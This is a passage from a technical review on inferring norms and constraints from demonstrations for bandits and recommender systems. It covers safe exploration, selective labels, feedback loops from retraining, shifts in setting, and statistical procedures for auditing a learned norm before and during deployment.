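1 + (reward gap of the safe option) / (safety margin of the safe option).

The reward gap is how much less reward the safe option gives than the best permitted one, and the safety margin is how far the safe option's cost lies below the limit. If the gap is 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the factor is 4. If the margin is only 0.02, the factor rises to 31, because starting from an option that barely meets the limit leaves little room to explore.

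Gangrade and Saligrama also give methods that work without a known safe option. These methods may violate the limit, but the total excess grows only as √(d³T). One draws several sets of plausible values in each round and uses the most favourable set.

In a simulation with nine features and nine constraints, the strict method never broke a constraint in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. The more lenient method accumulated a total excess of roughly 3,300 per run, an average of about 0.07 per round against a limit of 0.27. A bound that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, can therefore still allow substantial violations for a long time.

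The strict guarantee is hard to extend to decisions that depend on context. It still holds if one action is safe by a known margin in every context, but Gangrade and Saligrama consider this unrealistic. In medicine, for example, a dose that is safe for one patient may harm another. Designers are more likely to have a safe policy, which chooses a different action for each patient. The system then doesn't know how far below the limit that action lies for a new kind of patient, so it can't tell how far to move towards it. If patients arrive at random from a fixed population, the system may be able to learn these margins by regression, but the general case remains open. The lenient method that uses several draws extends to changing contexts, but without guaranteeing zero violations.

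### When nobody reports the cost

Nearly all of these algorithms receive feedback on the constraint after each action, but this feedback is usually unavailable for a norm learned from demonstrations. When a recommender shows a film, it receives the child's rating but not whether the parent approves. Feedback is easier to get when the norm concerns measurable harm. If the norm limits a drug's side effects, doctors can record them and a safe bandit can use the records.

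Amani and colleagues' algorithm doesn't observe the cost directly. It observes a loss that depends on the same unknown weights as the cost, and designers know the matrix that converts one into the other, so learning about the loss also narrows the estimate of the cost. This doesn't solve the problem here, because no such matrix links a child's ratings to a parent's rules.

Without cost feedback, the margins stop shrinking once teaching ends, and the √T regret bound no longer holds. The option with an estimated cost of 0.30 and a margin of 0.25 stays excluded forever. If it would earn 0.8 per round and the best option that passes the test earns 0.6, the system loses 0.2 every round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds.

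A system can keep its safety guarantee when the constraint is uncertain by playing only options that are acceptable under every plausible value of the weights φ. If the teaching data give a set of plausible values that contains the true φ with a probability of 95%, then with at least that probability the system never exceeds the limit on expected cost, however long it runs. The two-phase bandit described earlier lacks this protection because it keeps sampling φ from beliefs that it no longer updates.

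How designers choose the teaching questions affects the width of the margins. Lindner and colleagues compare questions fixed in advance with adaptive questions, which depend on earlier answers. The standard margins for adaptive questions are wider by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of features, or roughly three with ten features. Adaptive questions can still be worthwhile if they target the right options, but designers can't reuse the narrower margins for them.

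Freezing the cost estimates weakens a budget guarantee, because Pandit and colleagues' bound depends on those estimates improving as the system observes more costs. If a frozen estimate is too low by 0.02 in every round, the average cost can exceed the budget by that amount for as long as the system runs, which adds up to 1,000 over 50,000 rounds. A guarantee on realised cost holds only if designers also have a valid bound on the random variation. The conservative guarantee is unaffected because it depends only on rewards.

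All of this assumes the set of plausible weights is valid. The formula for the margin allows for noisy labels, but not for a model that leaves out part of the norm or for demonstrators who all make the same mistake. Inference from demonstrations without labels doesn't normally produce such a set, and the confidence levels available for ICRL did not reliably limit violations in tests.

Designers can add ε to the margin to allow for errors of this kind. In the example, with a margin of 0.15, the option still passes if ε is 0.05 but not if it is 0.10. The safety guarantee then holds if the model's error never exceeds ε, which designers have to establish from other evidence. Collecting more data of the same kind narrows the original margin but doesn't reduce ε.

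Sometimes no useful value of ε exists. Suppose each drug in the earlier example has a cost of 0.2 alone, and the two together have a cost of 1. A linear model fitted to patients who took one drug predicts 0.4 for the combination, so ε has to be 0.6 to cover the error. If the limit is 0.5, that margin also excludes each drug on its own, because 0.2 + 0.6 exceeds the limit.

### Asking a person about uncertain cases

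A system can ask about a film without showing it, so it can ask about options not yet known to be safe. Lindner and colleagues' method may likewise test unacceptable options while it learns, and only its final recommendation has to comply with the constraint. This suits their driving example because the tests take place in a simulator. In a small test with ten options, the method needed far fewer trials than one that tried only options it was sure were acceptable.

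Their method assumes a known reward, but an online recommender could use the same idea with intervals for both reward and cost. Suppose the limit is 0.50 and a film known to be permitted earns at least 0.6. The system would treat three other films as follows:

| Possible cost | Possible reward | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Doesn't ask, because the permitted film is better |
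| 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Doesn't ask, because the film is forbidden |
| 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Asks the parent |

Until the parent answers, the system shows only films whose upper bound is within the limit, so the safety guarantee still holds. The regret guarantee can also be restored if the parent answers enough questions. The linear analysis implies that the number needed is finite unless some option lies exactly on the limit, but it can be large. With ten features, noisy answers and an option 0.05 away from the limit, the worst case is around 10/0.05², or 4,000 questions. The extension to unknown rewards is untested.

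Without a simple model such as the linear one, a learner may cause a catastrophe even if it asks many questions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that never observes costs or rewards and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. They prove that if the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would always avoid one.

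The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. An answer in one region reveals nothing about the others. If the number of regions grows faster than the number of questions, the learner has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up until harm is nearly certain.

They then show that two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and an action the mentor considers right in one situation has to be nearly as safe in similar situations. Like the mentored learner described earlier, their algorithm queries the mentor in unfamiliar situations, but it also does so occasionally at random. The total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor then falls towards zero, which is a stronger result than a fall in the average extra risk.

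Over T rounds, the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner running for a million rounds would ask in about 10% of them with one dimension and about 72% with ten. A hospital could perhaps provide that much supervision for rare, dangerous decisions, but a parent could not for films. The learner is also only about as safe as the mentor who answers its questions.

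### Starting from what the demonstrators did

Demonstrations can provide the safe starting point that most of these methods need. If the parent obeyed their own norm, every film they chose for the child was acceptable at the time, so the system can return to such films when it is uncertain. In situations like those in the record, following the parent's policy adds no violations beyond the parent's own.

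A safe bandit needs to know how far the parent's choices lie below the limit, and the demonstrations don't show this. Kim and colleagues' conditions showed that demonstrators who pursue reward right up to the limit are the most informative for inferring a constraint, but such demonstrators have a safety margin of zero. Gangrade and Saligrama's factor is then infinite, and their strict method has no room to experiment. The parent's choices also vary with the child's age and the time of day, so they form a safe policy. The system therefore has to handle unknown margins in new contexts, which is an open problem.

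A learner that does not know the margins can still learn rewards by choosing only among blends of demonstrated behaviour. If the true costs are linear in the chosen features, the earlier result about blends guarantees that all of them are acceptable, without any cost feedback. A bandit could therefore explore within this set, and its regret against the best blend could still grow more slowly than T. However, it may earn less reward in every round than the best policy the norm allows.

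The system can decline to act in situations outside the record, as in Plaut's bandit method. That method assumes only that declining is always safe and that the baseline policy works well in familiar situations, so the demonstrators' policy can serve as the baseline even if it isn't safe everywhere.

New items are particularly difficult because the demonstrators never had a chance to choose them. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) notes that keeping a recommender close to its old policy makes it hard to explore new items. The paper's method starts close to the old policy and gradually allows larger departures, using recorded rewards to check that the new policy still performs well. Checking that the new policy still follows a norm would require the parent's judgements of the new films, since the child's ratings can't show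 whether those films are forbidden.

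## How a wrongly inferred norm spreads through an online system

Because ratings can't correct it, a mistake in the learned norm may last as long as the recommender runs. It can also spread, because it changes which films the system shows and therefore which data it collects. If designers later estimate the norm again from those data, they may repeat the mistake with more apparent evidence for it. Some of these steps follow directly from the algorithms, and researchers have proved or measured a few others, mostly in simulations. The claim that the steps form a full cycle so far rests only on reasoning.

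### When the learned norm is too lenient

In the earlier example with two films, the permitted film has a reward of 0.4 and a permissibility of 0.9, and the forbidden film has 0.9 and 0.1. At w = 0.5 they score 0.65 and 0.50, so the system correctly recommends the permitted film. If the system instead estimates the forbidden film's permissibility at 0.5, that film scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 and, random draws aside, the system recommends it every time the two compete. The child's high ratings confirm the reward estimate, but the permissibility estimate doesn't change.

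The violations may not start at once. With its permissibility estimated at 0.5, the forbidden film scores higher than the permitted one only when its estimated reward exceeds 0.8. If that reward estimate starts at 0.5, the system mostly shows the permitted film until it has tried the forbidden one a few times and learned how much the child likes it. A designer who checked the first week's recommendations might find almost nothing wrong.

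Rare errors matter in a large catalogue because the system picks the film with the highest score, so it tends to pick films whose permissibility it has overestimated. In this example, the forbidden film outscores the permitted one if its estimated permissibility is above 0.4. Suppose the estimates for such films centre on the correct value of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each film then has a 2.3% chance of an estimate above 0.4. With 50 such films and independent errors, the chance that at least one outscores the permitted film is 68%.

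The film experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues suggests that more teaching before launch doesn't always help. With random questions and w = 0.5, the system committed 200 to 266 violations in 50,000 rounds, whether it had received 10,000 answers or 100,000. As in the warfarin experiment, it may have ranked the options correctly but underestimated the differences between them, although random draws could also explain the result.

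An early sign of a wrongly inferred norm is that the system recommends a film for its high reward despite a middling permissibility estimate. Designers can record each recommended film's margin, which is how far its permissibility estimate would have to fall before the system chose something else. For the film estimated at 0.5, the margin is only 0.1. Designers can then teach the system again, starting with the films that have the smallest margins and that it shows most often. If the estimate of 0.5 carries the weight of 20 earlier answers about similar films, six new answers of "forbidden" lower it to 10/26, or about 0.38, and the system returns to the permitted film.

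### When the learned norm is too strict

Suppose the parent would allow a comedy that would earn a reward of 0.9, but the system estimates its permissibility at 0.1 when it should be 0.9. Even if the system knew the comedy's reward, it would score the comedy at only 0.50 and keep showing the film that scores 0.65. It would lose 0.5 units of reward every round, or 500 after 1,000 rounds.

The system is also unlikely to discover the loss. It shows the comedy only if it draws a reward above 1.2 for it, although no real reward exceeds 1. If the system's belief about the reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this happens in about 1% of rounds. From those showings, the system would learn how much the child likes the comedy, but not that the parent allows it. A hard filter prevents even these showings, so the system doesn't learn the reward either.

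Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision-maker observes outcomes only for the cases that earlier decisions let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have appeared in court or committed another crime, which is what risk-assessment tools are meant to predict. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the problem after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recoveries doctors observe. Those decisions may depend on the same prognosis that a model is supposed to improve.

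Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how badly retraining on accepted cases can go. Their example, put here in terms of loans, has two groups, one with 90% of the applicants and the other with 10%. Every applicant would repay. The model has a single parameter θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. Raising θ increases the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and lowers it for the large one. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance is at least one half.

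If the lender had every outcome, the best value of θ would be 0, and the lender would accept everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only the small group. All of them repay, so retraining on their records moves θ directly to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model now gives the large group a 0.7% chance of repaying. Nobody's behaviour has changed, and all the lender's records are consistent with the model. The example shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

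The proposed remedy is to include rejected applicants when retraining the model. The lender uses the real outcomes of accepted applicants and assumes only that each rejected applicant's chance of repaying lies within some interval. It then trains the model against the worst case within those intervals. The error from one retraining has a proven upper limit proportional to the share of applicants rejected times the average width of their intervals. If the lender rejects 90% of applicants and knows nothing about them, this product is 0.9. If other evidence puts their chance of repaying between 80% and 100%, it falls to 0.18. In a simulated lending task, the method's results were close to those of retraining with every outcome available.

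Guessing the missing outcomes from the accepted cases is less reliable. Lenders have long tried this, calling it reject inference, but *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a test in which the assumption behind it held only under narrow conditions. Disagreement between decision-makers offers better evidence. If one doctor prescribes a drug that a stricter colleague withholds from similar patients, the first doctor's records show some of the outcomes missing from the second's.

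A recommender that has learned a norm gets less useful feedback on its mistakes than a lender does. A lender who accepts a bad applicant eventually sees the default, but a recommender that shows a forbidden film receives only a rating, which doesn't indicate whether the film was allowed. Trying excluded options can therefore reveal how much reward the system loses by excluding them, but someone still has to say whether the norm allows them.

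*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) analyses a similar gate, which scores possible actions and suppresses those with low scores. If the gate suppresses a good action, the system never observes the outcome, so the score is never corrected. Adding randomness to the choice among the remaining actions doesn't help, because the suppressed ones still have zero probability. The paper's solution is to reserve a fixed share of trials for actions drawn from the whole pool, or to check suppressed actions at a known rate that does not depend on their scores.

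For a norm, designers should use this reserved share to ask the parent questions, since most excluded films are probably excluded for good reason. At a rate of 1%, the parent would answer 100 questions over 10,000 rounds. If the system has excluded 500 films, it would ask about any particular one only once in 50,000 rounds on average, so it has to apply each answer to similar films as well. It also shouldn't ask only about films that it almost permits, because then it would never ask about the comedy with an estimate of 0.1.

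Searches for titles that the system never shows, and parents putting on excluded films themselves, are better signs that the system is too strict than the ratings, which don't show the problem early.

### When the system's own choices become demonstrations

Using a recommender's log of choices as extra demonstrations is risky for methods that infer hard constraints, such as Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm, because one violation in the log can be enough to stop them from inferring the norm. Designers may still be tempted to do so, because after a year the log contains far more choices than the parent made.

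In the earlier route example, five drivers all took route C, and the algorithm forbade A and B. If the data also include one trip on A from an automated car's log, the algorithm can no longer forbid A. Forbidding B still improves the fit by 0.28, well above the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm forbids B. The model then predicts that 88% of trips will use A, which none of the five drivers took. A car that maximises reward under this constraint will use A every time, and each trip adds another demonstration of A.

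This can happen even when violations are rare. At the film experiment's violation rate of 0.4%, a log of 1,000 choices has a 98% chance of containing at least one violation. If the norm consists of a single rule, that violation breaks it. Later work still assumes clean data. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) allows demonstrators to earn less reward than they could, but requires every demonstration to obey the constraint.

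Soft constraints allow some violations, and the rate they allow can grow in a system that reuses its logs. Suppose designers set each new limit to the violation rate in the latest log, and the system exceeds each limit by half because of estimation errors. A violation rate of 2% in the parent's choices then rises to 3%, 4.5%, 6.8% and 10.1% over four retrainings. If the designers instead set the limit from the parent's choices each time, the system's rate stays at 3%.

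In the benchmark described earlier, Liu and colleagues produced the bad demonstrations by making the simulated experts take random actions. A recommender instead violates the norm by choosing forbidden films when their reward is high. People's avoidance of these films is also the strongest evidence that they are forbidden, so a contaminated log may do more damage than the benchmark suggests, though the benchmark did not test this.

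A wrongly avoided option has the opposite effect. In the earlier apple example, each choice that complied with a rule multiplied the odds of the rule by about 2.9. Suppose a recommender assigns a 50% probability to a mistaken rule and follows it as a precaution. If designers count six of the recommender's own choices as demonstrations, the probability rises to 99.8%. But the recommender would have made the same choices whether or not the parent had such a rule, so the correct multiplier is 1 and the probability should have stayed at 50%.

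Designers can avoid both errors by recording who made each choice and leaving the system's choices out of the inference. They should also record which options were on offer. A parent who picks from a list that the recommender has already filtered can't choose a hidden film, so the choice is no evidence against that film. Pooling the two logs and relying on the algorithm to separate them is riskier. Qiao, Liu and colleagues point out in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* that it is hard to explain the behavior of demonstrators who obey different constraints with a single constraint. This applies to a parent and a recommender with a mistaken norm. Their algorithm is designed for mixed data, but here the designers already know where each record came from.

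To catch the spread of a wrongly inferred norm early, operators can infer the norm twice, once from all the records and once from people's choices alone. If the norm becomes more or less certain when no person has made a new choice, the change must come from the system's own logged decisions.

### When recommendations change the people

If the child's taste changes, an error that did no harm can start to cause violations. Suppose the system estimates the forbidden film's permissibility at 0.3 instead of the correct 0.1. The film scores 0.60, still below the permitted film's 0.65. Then the child tires of the permitted film, and that film's reward drops from 0.4 to 0.2, which lowers its score to 0.55. The system switches to the forbidden film, although its estimate of the norm has not changed. With the correct estimate, the forbidden film would have scored 0.50, and the system would have kept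 choosing the permitted film.

Performative prediction is the study of models that change the people they make predictions about. Its best-known theorem, which Valdrighi and colleagues restate, gives a condition under which a model converges to a stable one when designers repeatedly retrain it on the latest data. The condition depends on how far the population shifts when the model changes, how strongly the training signal reacts to that shift, and how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the product of the first two, divided by the third, is below 1, the models converge. At a ratio of 0.5, each retraining at least halves the remaining distance to the stable model, so five retrainings leave at most about 3% of it.

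A stable model is the best one for the population it has produced. If the loss measures only enjoyment, the model can be stable while showing forbidden films to a child who has come to like them. The theorem also assumes that designers observe everyone's outcomes, and the loan example shows what can happen when they don't.

A field experiment provides more direct evidence that trying to enforce a norm can change what a recommender learns. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted people to stop watching late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed, but only for randomly chosen users. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for several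 weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. These users rarely saw it, so they gave the recommender little evidence that they wanted more. The reminders produced a burst of positive responses, and the recommender then showed more related videos. Random assignment provides convincing evidence that the reminders increased use. The explanation is less certain, though it fits the platform's records of what users saw afterwards. The platform had stated its aim openly rather than inferring it from demonstrations, so the experiment shows how the feedback loop works but doesn't measure the effect of a wrong inference.

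Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated retraining a recommender at regular intervals over a longer period, starting from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. Simulated users sometimes picked from the recommendations and sometimes chose for themselves. At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often appeared to have more varied consumption. But when the researchers held fixed the share of choices that came from recommendations and tracked the same users over time, variety declined with every recommender they tested.

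The share mainly affected the level of variety, not its downward trend. Part of the decline may therefore come from the simulated users, who drew most of their own choices from popular or familiar items. But if real users behave similarly, a recommender will have less and less data on the kinds of film it rarely shows, including any it has wrongly excluded.

An early sign is a change in ratings or in the mix of films between retrainings, which a single snapshot can miss. A platform can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old policy and compare them with the other users for weeks. It should measure the behavior the norm concerns, such as hours of late-night viewing, as well as how people respond to the intervention. Luo and colleagues' results also suggest marking responses that an intervention produced, so that designers can decide whether the recommender should learn from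 them. When tastes have clearly shifted, the parent needs to teach the system again, starting with the films whose scores have moved closest to the top.

### When the setting changes

A system may also violate a correct constraint after moving to a setting where the same actions have different effects. Suppose a delivery robot takes five steps past a forbidden area, with a 1% chance of slipping into it at each step. Its total risk is 4.9%, within a limit of 10%. On a smoother floor, the risk per step is 3% and the total rises to 14.1%. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for constraints that designers already know, by requiring the policy to meet them under a range of possible conditions.

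A mismatch between the conditions a system assumes and those the demonstrators faced can also distort the constraints it infers. For example, a learner that assumes the floor was less slippery than it was may mistake the demonstrators' caution for part of the norm. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification*, show that differences between training and deployment can make inferred constraints much less reliable and lead to unsafe movements.

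Their method adds an opponent to the training simulation. The opponent disturbs the effects of the system's actions to represent how the real setting might differ. The system learns a policy that stays safe despite these disturbances, and the method adjusts the constraint until the system's behaviour matches the demonstrations. The method worked in discrete and continuous test tasks. However, as Yue and colleagues note, it covers only a limited set of variations that designers specify in advance. If the opponent can raise the robot's risk of slipping to 3% per step, the policy has no particular protection against a risk of 6%.

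Yue and colleagues changed both the reward and the effects of actions in four small grid worlds, raising the probability of a random move from 5% to 10% and the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Penalties learned in the old setting led to violations in the new one, while explicit constraints did not. Their proof that a learned constraint remains safe applies only to hard constraints, and only to choices that are forbidden in both settings. With a soft constraint, a change in the effects of actions can still make the policy unsafe.

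Designers can often detect this kind of change before any violation occurs, because the system can compare predicted effects with observed ones. If the robot's model predicts a slip on 1% of steps, the robot should slip about twice in 200 steps. Six or more slips would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The robot can then take a wider route while designers collect demonstrations in the new setting.

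The comparison fails if a new setting changes the norm but not the effects of actions. A parent may allow thrillers on the living-room television because the parent and child watch them together. If the family then installs the same recommender on the child's tablet, it may predict what the child will enjoy as accurately as before, but the norm it inferred will be too lenient. The new device is the only early sign of this problem, so the system should ask the parent about thrillers again before it recommends one there.

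## Auditing a learned norm before and during deployment

A learned norm can be wrong even when the ratings and logs look normal, so an auditor has to compare the system's decisions with fresh human judgements. The first audit should come before launch, when no mistake has yet affected the data the system collects, and audits should continue as long as the system keeps learning. The table sets out a procedure, and the auditor should fix every limit in it before seeing any results.

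| Step | Access needed | What counts as failure | What the step cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Examine the demonstrations | Original records, including who made each choice and which options were available | No useful examples for a context the system will serve, or a disagreement that nobody has resolved | Mistakes that all the demonstrators share |
| 2. Test the learned constraint | Its verdict on any case the auditor submits, and new people to label the cases | Too many errors in either direction, or a wrong answer to a change in one feature | What the system will choose once reward counts too |
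| 3. Test the whole system | A copy in which the auditor can change w and the reward estimates | Violations above the limit at the weight the system will use, or more lost reward than the designers accepted | How the system will behave after learning something the test didn't anticipate |
| 4. Estimate outcomes from logs | Past decisions, their probabilities and their outcomes | Estimated harm above the limit, or a log that doesn't cover the new policy's choices | Outcomes of options that the log never contains |
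| 5. Sample decisions | Random decisions from each group of users, and people to label them | More violations in any group than the plan allows | Violations too rare for the sample size |
| 6. Monitor the live system | Alarms, stored earlier versions and people's appeals | An alarm that nobody acts on, or an earlier version that the operator can't restore | Errors that no sample includes and nobody reports |

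### Checking the demonstrations

The auditor first sorts the demonstrations by person and by context, such as the child's age, the device and the time of day. The number of records in each context matters less than how often someone had both the opportunity and an incentive to make a doubtful choice. If a parent recorded 400 evenings of films, all on the living-room television, the demonstrations still don't cover the child's tablet. The auditor also checks whether the demonstrations include the system's own choices, since these can spread an error.

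High overall agreement between demonstrators can hide disagreement about the cases that matter. Suppose two parents label the same 100 films, each forbids ten, and they agree on 90. Then they both forbid only five films, a third of the 15 that at least one of them forbids. No constraint can match both parents on the other ten, so the auditor should return those films to the parents, who have to decide whether one parent's objection is enough to forbid a film.

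### Testing the learned constraint on its own

The test cases need labels from people who didn't supply the demonstrations. A parent who wrongly thinks a violent cartoon is harmless will probably repeat the mistake when labelling it for the audit, but a grandparent might notice it. However, the grandparent may also follow a slightly different norm. The auditor can measure this difference by having the new labellers judge some of the original demonstrations. If they reject 8% of those and disagree with the learned norm on a similar share of new cases, that disagreement is little evidence that the inference went wrong.

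Some of the cases should come from data the designers held out of training. They should hold out whole series, patients or weeks, because a constraint trained on nine episodes of a series will easily classify the tenth. The auditor should also count wrongly permitted and wrongly forbidden cases separately, because if 5% of films are forbidden, a constraint that permits everything is still right 95% of the time.

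An auditor can find errors that don't show up in an average by comparing pairs of cases that differ in one relevant feature. In the warfarin experiment, the norm forbade the drug only for patients who had both of two artificial features. Adding the second feature should therefore lower the drug's permissibility from 1 to 0 for a patient who already has the first, and leave it unchanged for anyone else. If the four combinations of features are equally common, the best linear estimate falls by 0.5 in both cases. The auditor can find this error with four hypothetical patients. Pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a film's poster, should get the same verdict.

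A random sample contains few borderline cases, so the auditor should add some whose estimated permissibility is close to the point where the system's decision changes. The auditor still needs other cases, because borderline cases alone would miss a large error, such as the acceptable comedy with an estimated permissibility of 0.1. If the norm is a list of sentences, the auditor can also read it, but still has to test how the system applies it.

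### Testing the whole system at several weights

A high reward can outweigh even an accurate constraint, so the auditor next runs a copy of the complete system on the same situations at several values of w. For each value, the auditor records the share of decisions that violate the norm and the reward lost compared with the best option the labellers consider acceptable.

The tests should include reward estimates that the system hasn't reached yet. In the earlier example with two films, the system obeyed the norm if w was above 0.385, so w = 0.4 would pass. If the child grows to like the forbidden film more and its reward rises from 0.9 to 1, the threshold rises to about 0.43, and the same system starts to recommend it. Testers can find this problem before launch by setting the rewards of forbidden options to their maximum in the copy.

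Designers also need to test closely spaced values of w around the one they plan to use. In the Pac-Man experiment, the agent went from eating many ghosts to almost none between w = 0.215 and w = 0.22. A system that passes with w just above such a jump could fail after a small change in its estimates. If a system switches between two policies, its log records which one was in control, but people still have to label the actions.

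### What logs can estimate about a new policy

An auditor often has to judge a new policy before anyone uses it. This is fairly simple when people can recognise a violation from the situation and the choice alone. The auditor runs the policy on recorded situations, without acting on its choices, and has people label which choices violate the norm. Labels aren't enough when the norm concerns an outcome, such as a drug's side effects, or when the auditor wants to know how much reward the policy loses, because nobody has observed the outcomes of the new choices.

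Off-policy evaluation estimates these outcomes from decisions that the old policy made. For n recorded decisions, a common estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the outcome of taking action aᵢ in situation xᵢ, μ is the probability that the old policy would take that action, and π is the probability that the new one would. The ratio gives more weight to choices that the new policy would make more often.

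Suppose the old policy gave a high dose to 1% of patients, and the new one would give it to 10%. Each recorded high-dose patient then counts ten times when estimating the new policy's results. A log of 1,000 patients contains only about ten such patients, so one case of serious bleeding among them adds a percentage point to the new policy's estimated bleeding rate. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020) notes that off-policy evaluation often needs a lot of data and gives estimates with high variance.

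The method fails for options that the log never contains. If the new policy would give 30% of patients a drug that the old one never prescribed, the formula adds nothing for those patients, which amounts to assuming that the drug never causes bleeding. The auditor can detect the gap because the ratios should average about 1, but here they average 0.7. Rescaling them to average 1 hides the problem, since the calculation then assumes that the new drug causes bleeding as often as the new policy's other treatments.

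A learned norm that works as a hard filter creates this gap for every film it excludes. A system that always picks the highest-scoring option creates a similar gap, since every other option had zero probability of being chosen in that situation. Thompson sampling covers more options, but designers need to record the probability of each choice when it is made, or at least store the posterior distribution used to make it.

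### How many decisions to check

If a system breaks the norm in a share p of its decisions, a random sample of n decisions contains no violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the violation rate of roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. If a sample of 300 decisions contains no violations, the limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 decisions without a violation.

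Good systems often fail a test with a sample this small. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 decisions without a violation. The auditor can instead plan a larger sample and allow some violations. With 1,950 decisions and up to 12 violations, the confidence is still 95%, and a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes about 80% of the time. The auditor has to choose both numbers in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they keep sampling until the result looks good.

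A system can also have a low average violation rate and still treat one group badly. If a norm protects patients who make up 2% of the traffic, a random sample of 300 decisions includes about six of them. Six decisions without a violation are compatible with a violation rate as high as 39% for that group. Finding 300 of these patients by random sampling would take about 15,000 decisions, so the auditor should sample from the group directly. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor weights each group's result by its share of the traffic.

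Testing many groups makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If ten groups each have a true violation rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will show no violations in 300 decisions. Raising the confidence for each group to 99.5%, which takes about 530 decisions per group, lowers this chance to about 5%.

These figures hold only if the decisions are independent and labellers notice every violation. If labellers miss one violation in five, the upper limit supported by 300 apparently clean decisions rises from 1% to 1.25%. And 300 recommendations to one child may all depend on the same few estimates, so they provide less evidence about the system than one recommendation to each of 300 children. No parent will label 30,000 decisions, but an operator could pool that many from different households. The result would describe the average household, and a particular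 child's filter could be much worse.

### Tests of alignment and of inferred rewards

Brown and colleagues look for the smallest set of questions that can test whether a system shares a person's values, and they compare this to a driving test. They call a policy aligned to within ε if, from every state, its expected total reward by the person's own standard is at most ε below the best possible. The test should also limit both the chance that a misaligned system passes and the chance that an aligned one fails.

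The following example, with invented numbers, shows why a few questions can be enough. A parent values a film at its enjoyment minus twice its violence. Film A scores 0.9 for enjoyment and 0.5 for violence, film B scores 0.4 and 0, and film C scores 0.9 and 0.1, so the parent prefers C to B and B to A. Suppose the system values a film at its enjoyment minus v times its violence, where v is unknown. It prefers B to A only if v is above 1, and C to B only if v is below 5. The auditor can therefore confirm with two questions that the system ranks all three films as the parent does, without finding out whether v is exactly 2.

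Brown and colleagues prove that such tests can verify exact alignment if the system always maximises its reward and its reward is linear in features the tester also uses. The tester has to know their own reward and be able to query the system's rewards, values or preferences. Watching the system's actions isn't enough, because a system that is indifferent between all the films may happen to pick the right one throughout the test. Brown and colleagues also propose an approximate test for people who can't state their values, which they tried in a driving simulation.

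These conditions are hard for an online recommender to meet. It can pass the test and give different answers a month later because its reward estimates have changed. The definition also treats a violation as a loss of value, so a system can be aligned to within ε and still break a norm if the loss is small enough.

Bayesian audits instead estimate which rewards could explain a system's behaviour, and how uncertain that estimate is. In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), Bou, Patel and colleagues tested this approach on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They inferred a range of plausible rewards by comparing the trained models' outputs with the original models', adding the evidence in five rounds.

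In one model, the five-round audit gave a far more certain estimate of the reward than a single-round audit. It was somewhat better at scoring single texts, but no better at identifying which of two outputs came from the trained model (75.2% correct, compared with 76.0% for the single-round audit). Growing certainty about a norm therefore doesn't prove that the estimate is becoming more accurate.

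Bou and colleagues also planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and checked whether the audit could flag the affected outputs. Uncertainty about the reward ranked an affected output above a clean one about 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for an ordinary toxicity score, which is little better than guessing. However, this uncertainty was almost perfectly correlated with distance from the training data, as expected for a linear model. The check can therefore find unfamiliar cases, but it may miss a familiar one that every demonstrator got wrong.

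The last stage of the audit, in which the researchers trained the original model on the inferred reward, may be the most useful for checking a learned norm. Trained on the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing meaningless fragments. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without this problem. Designers could similarly train a fresh policy under a learned constraint and have people label its choices, because training a policy to maximize reward will expose gaps that ordinary test cases miss. So far, the evidence for this kind of audit comes from linear rewards and from classifiers used in place of human judgement.

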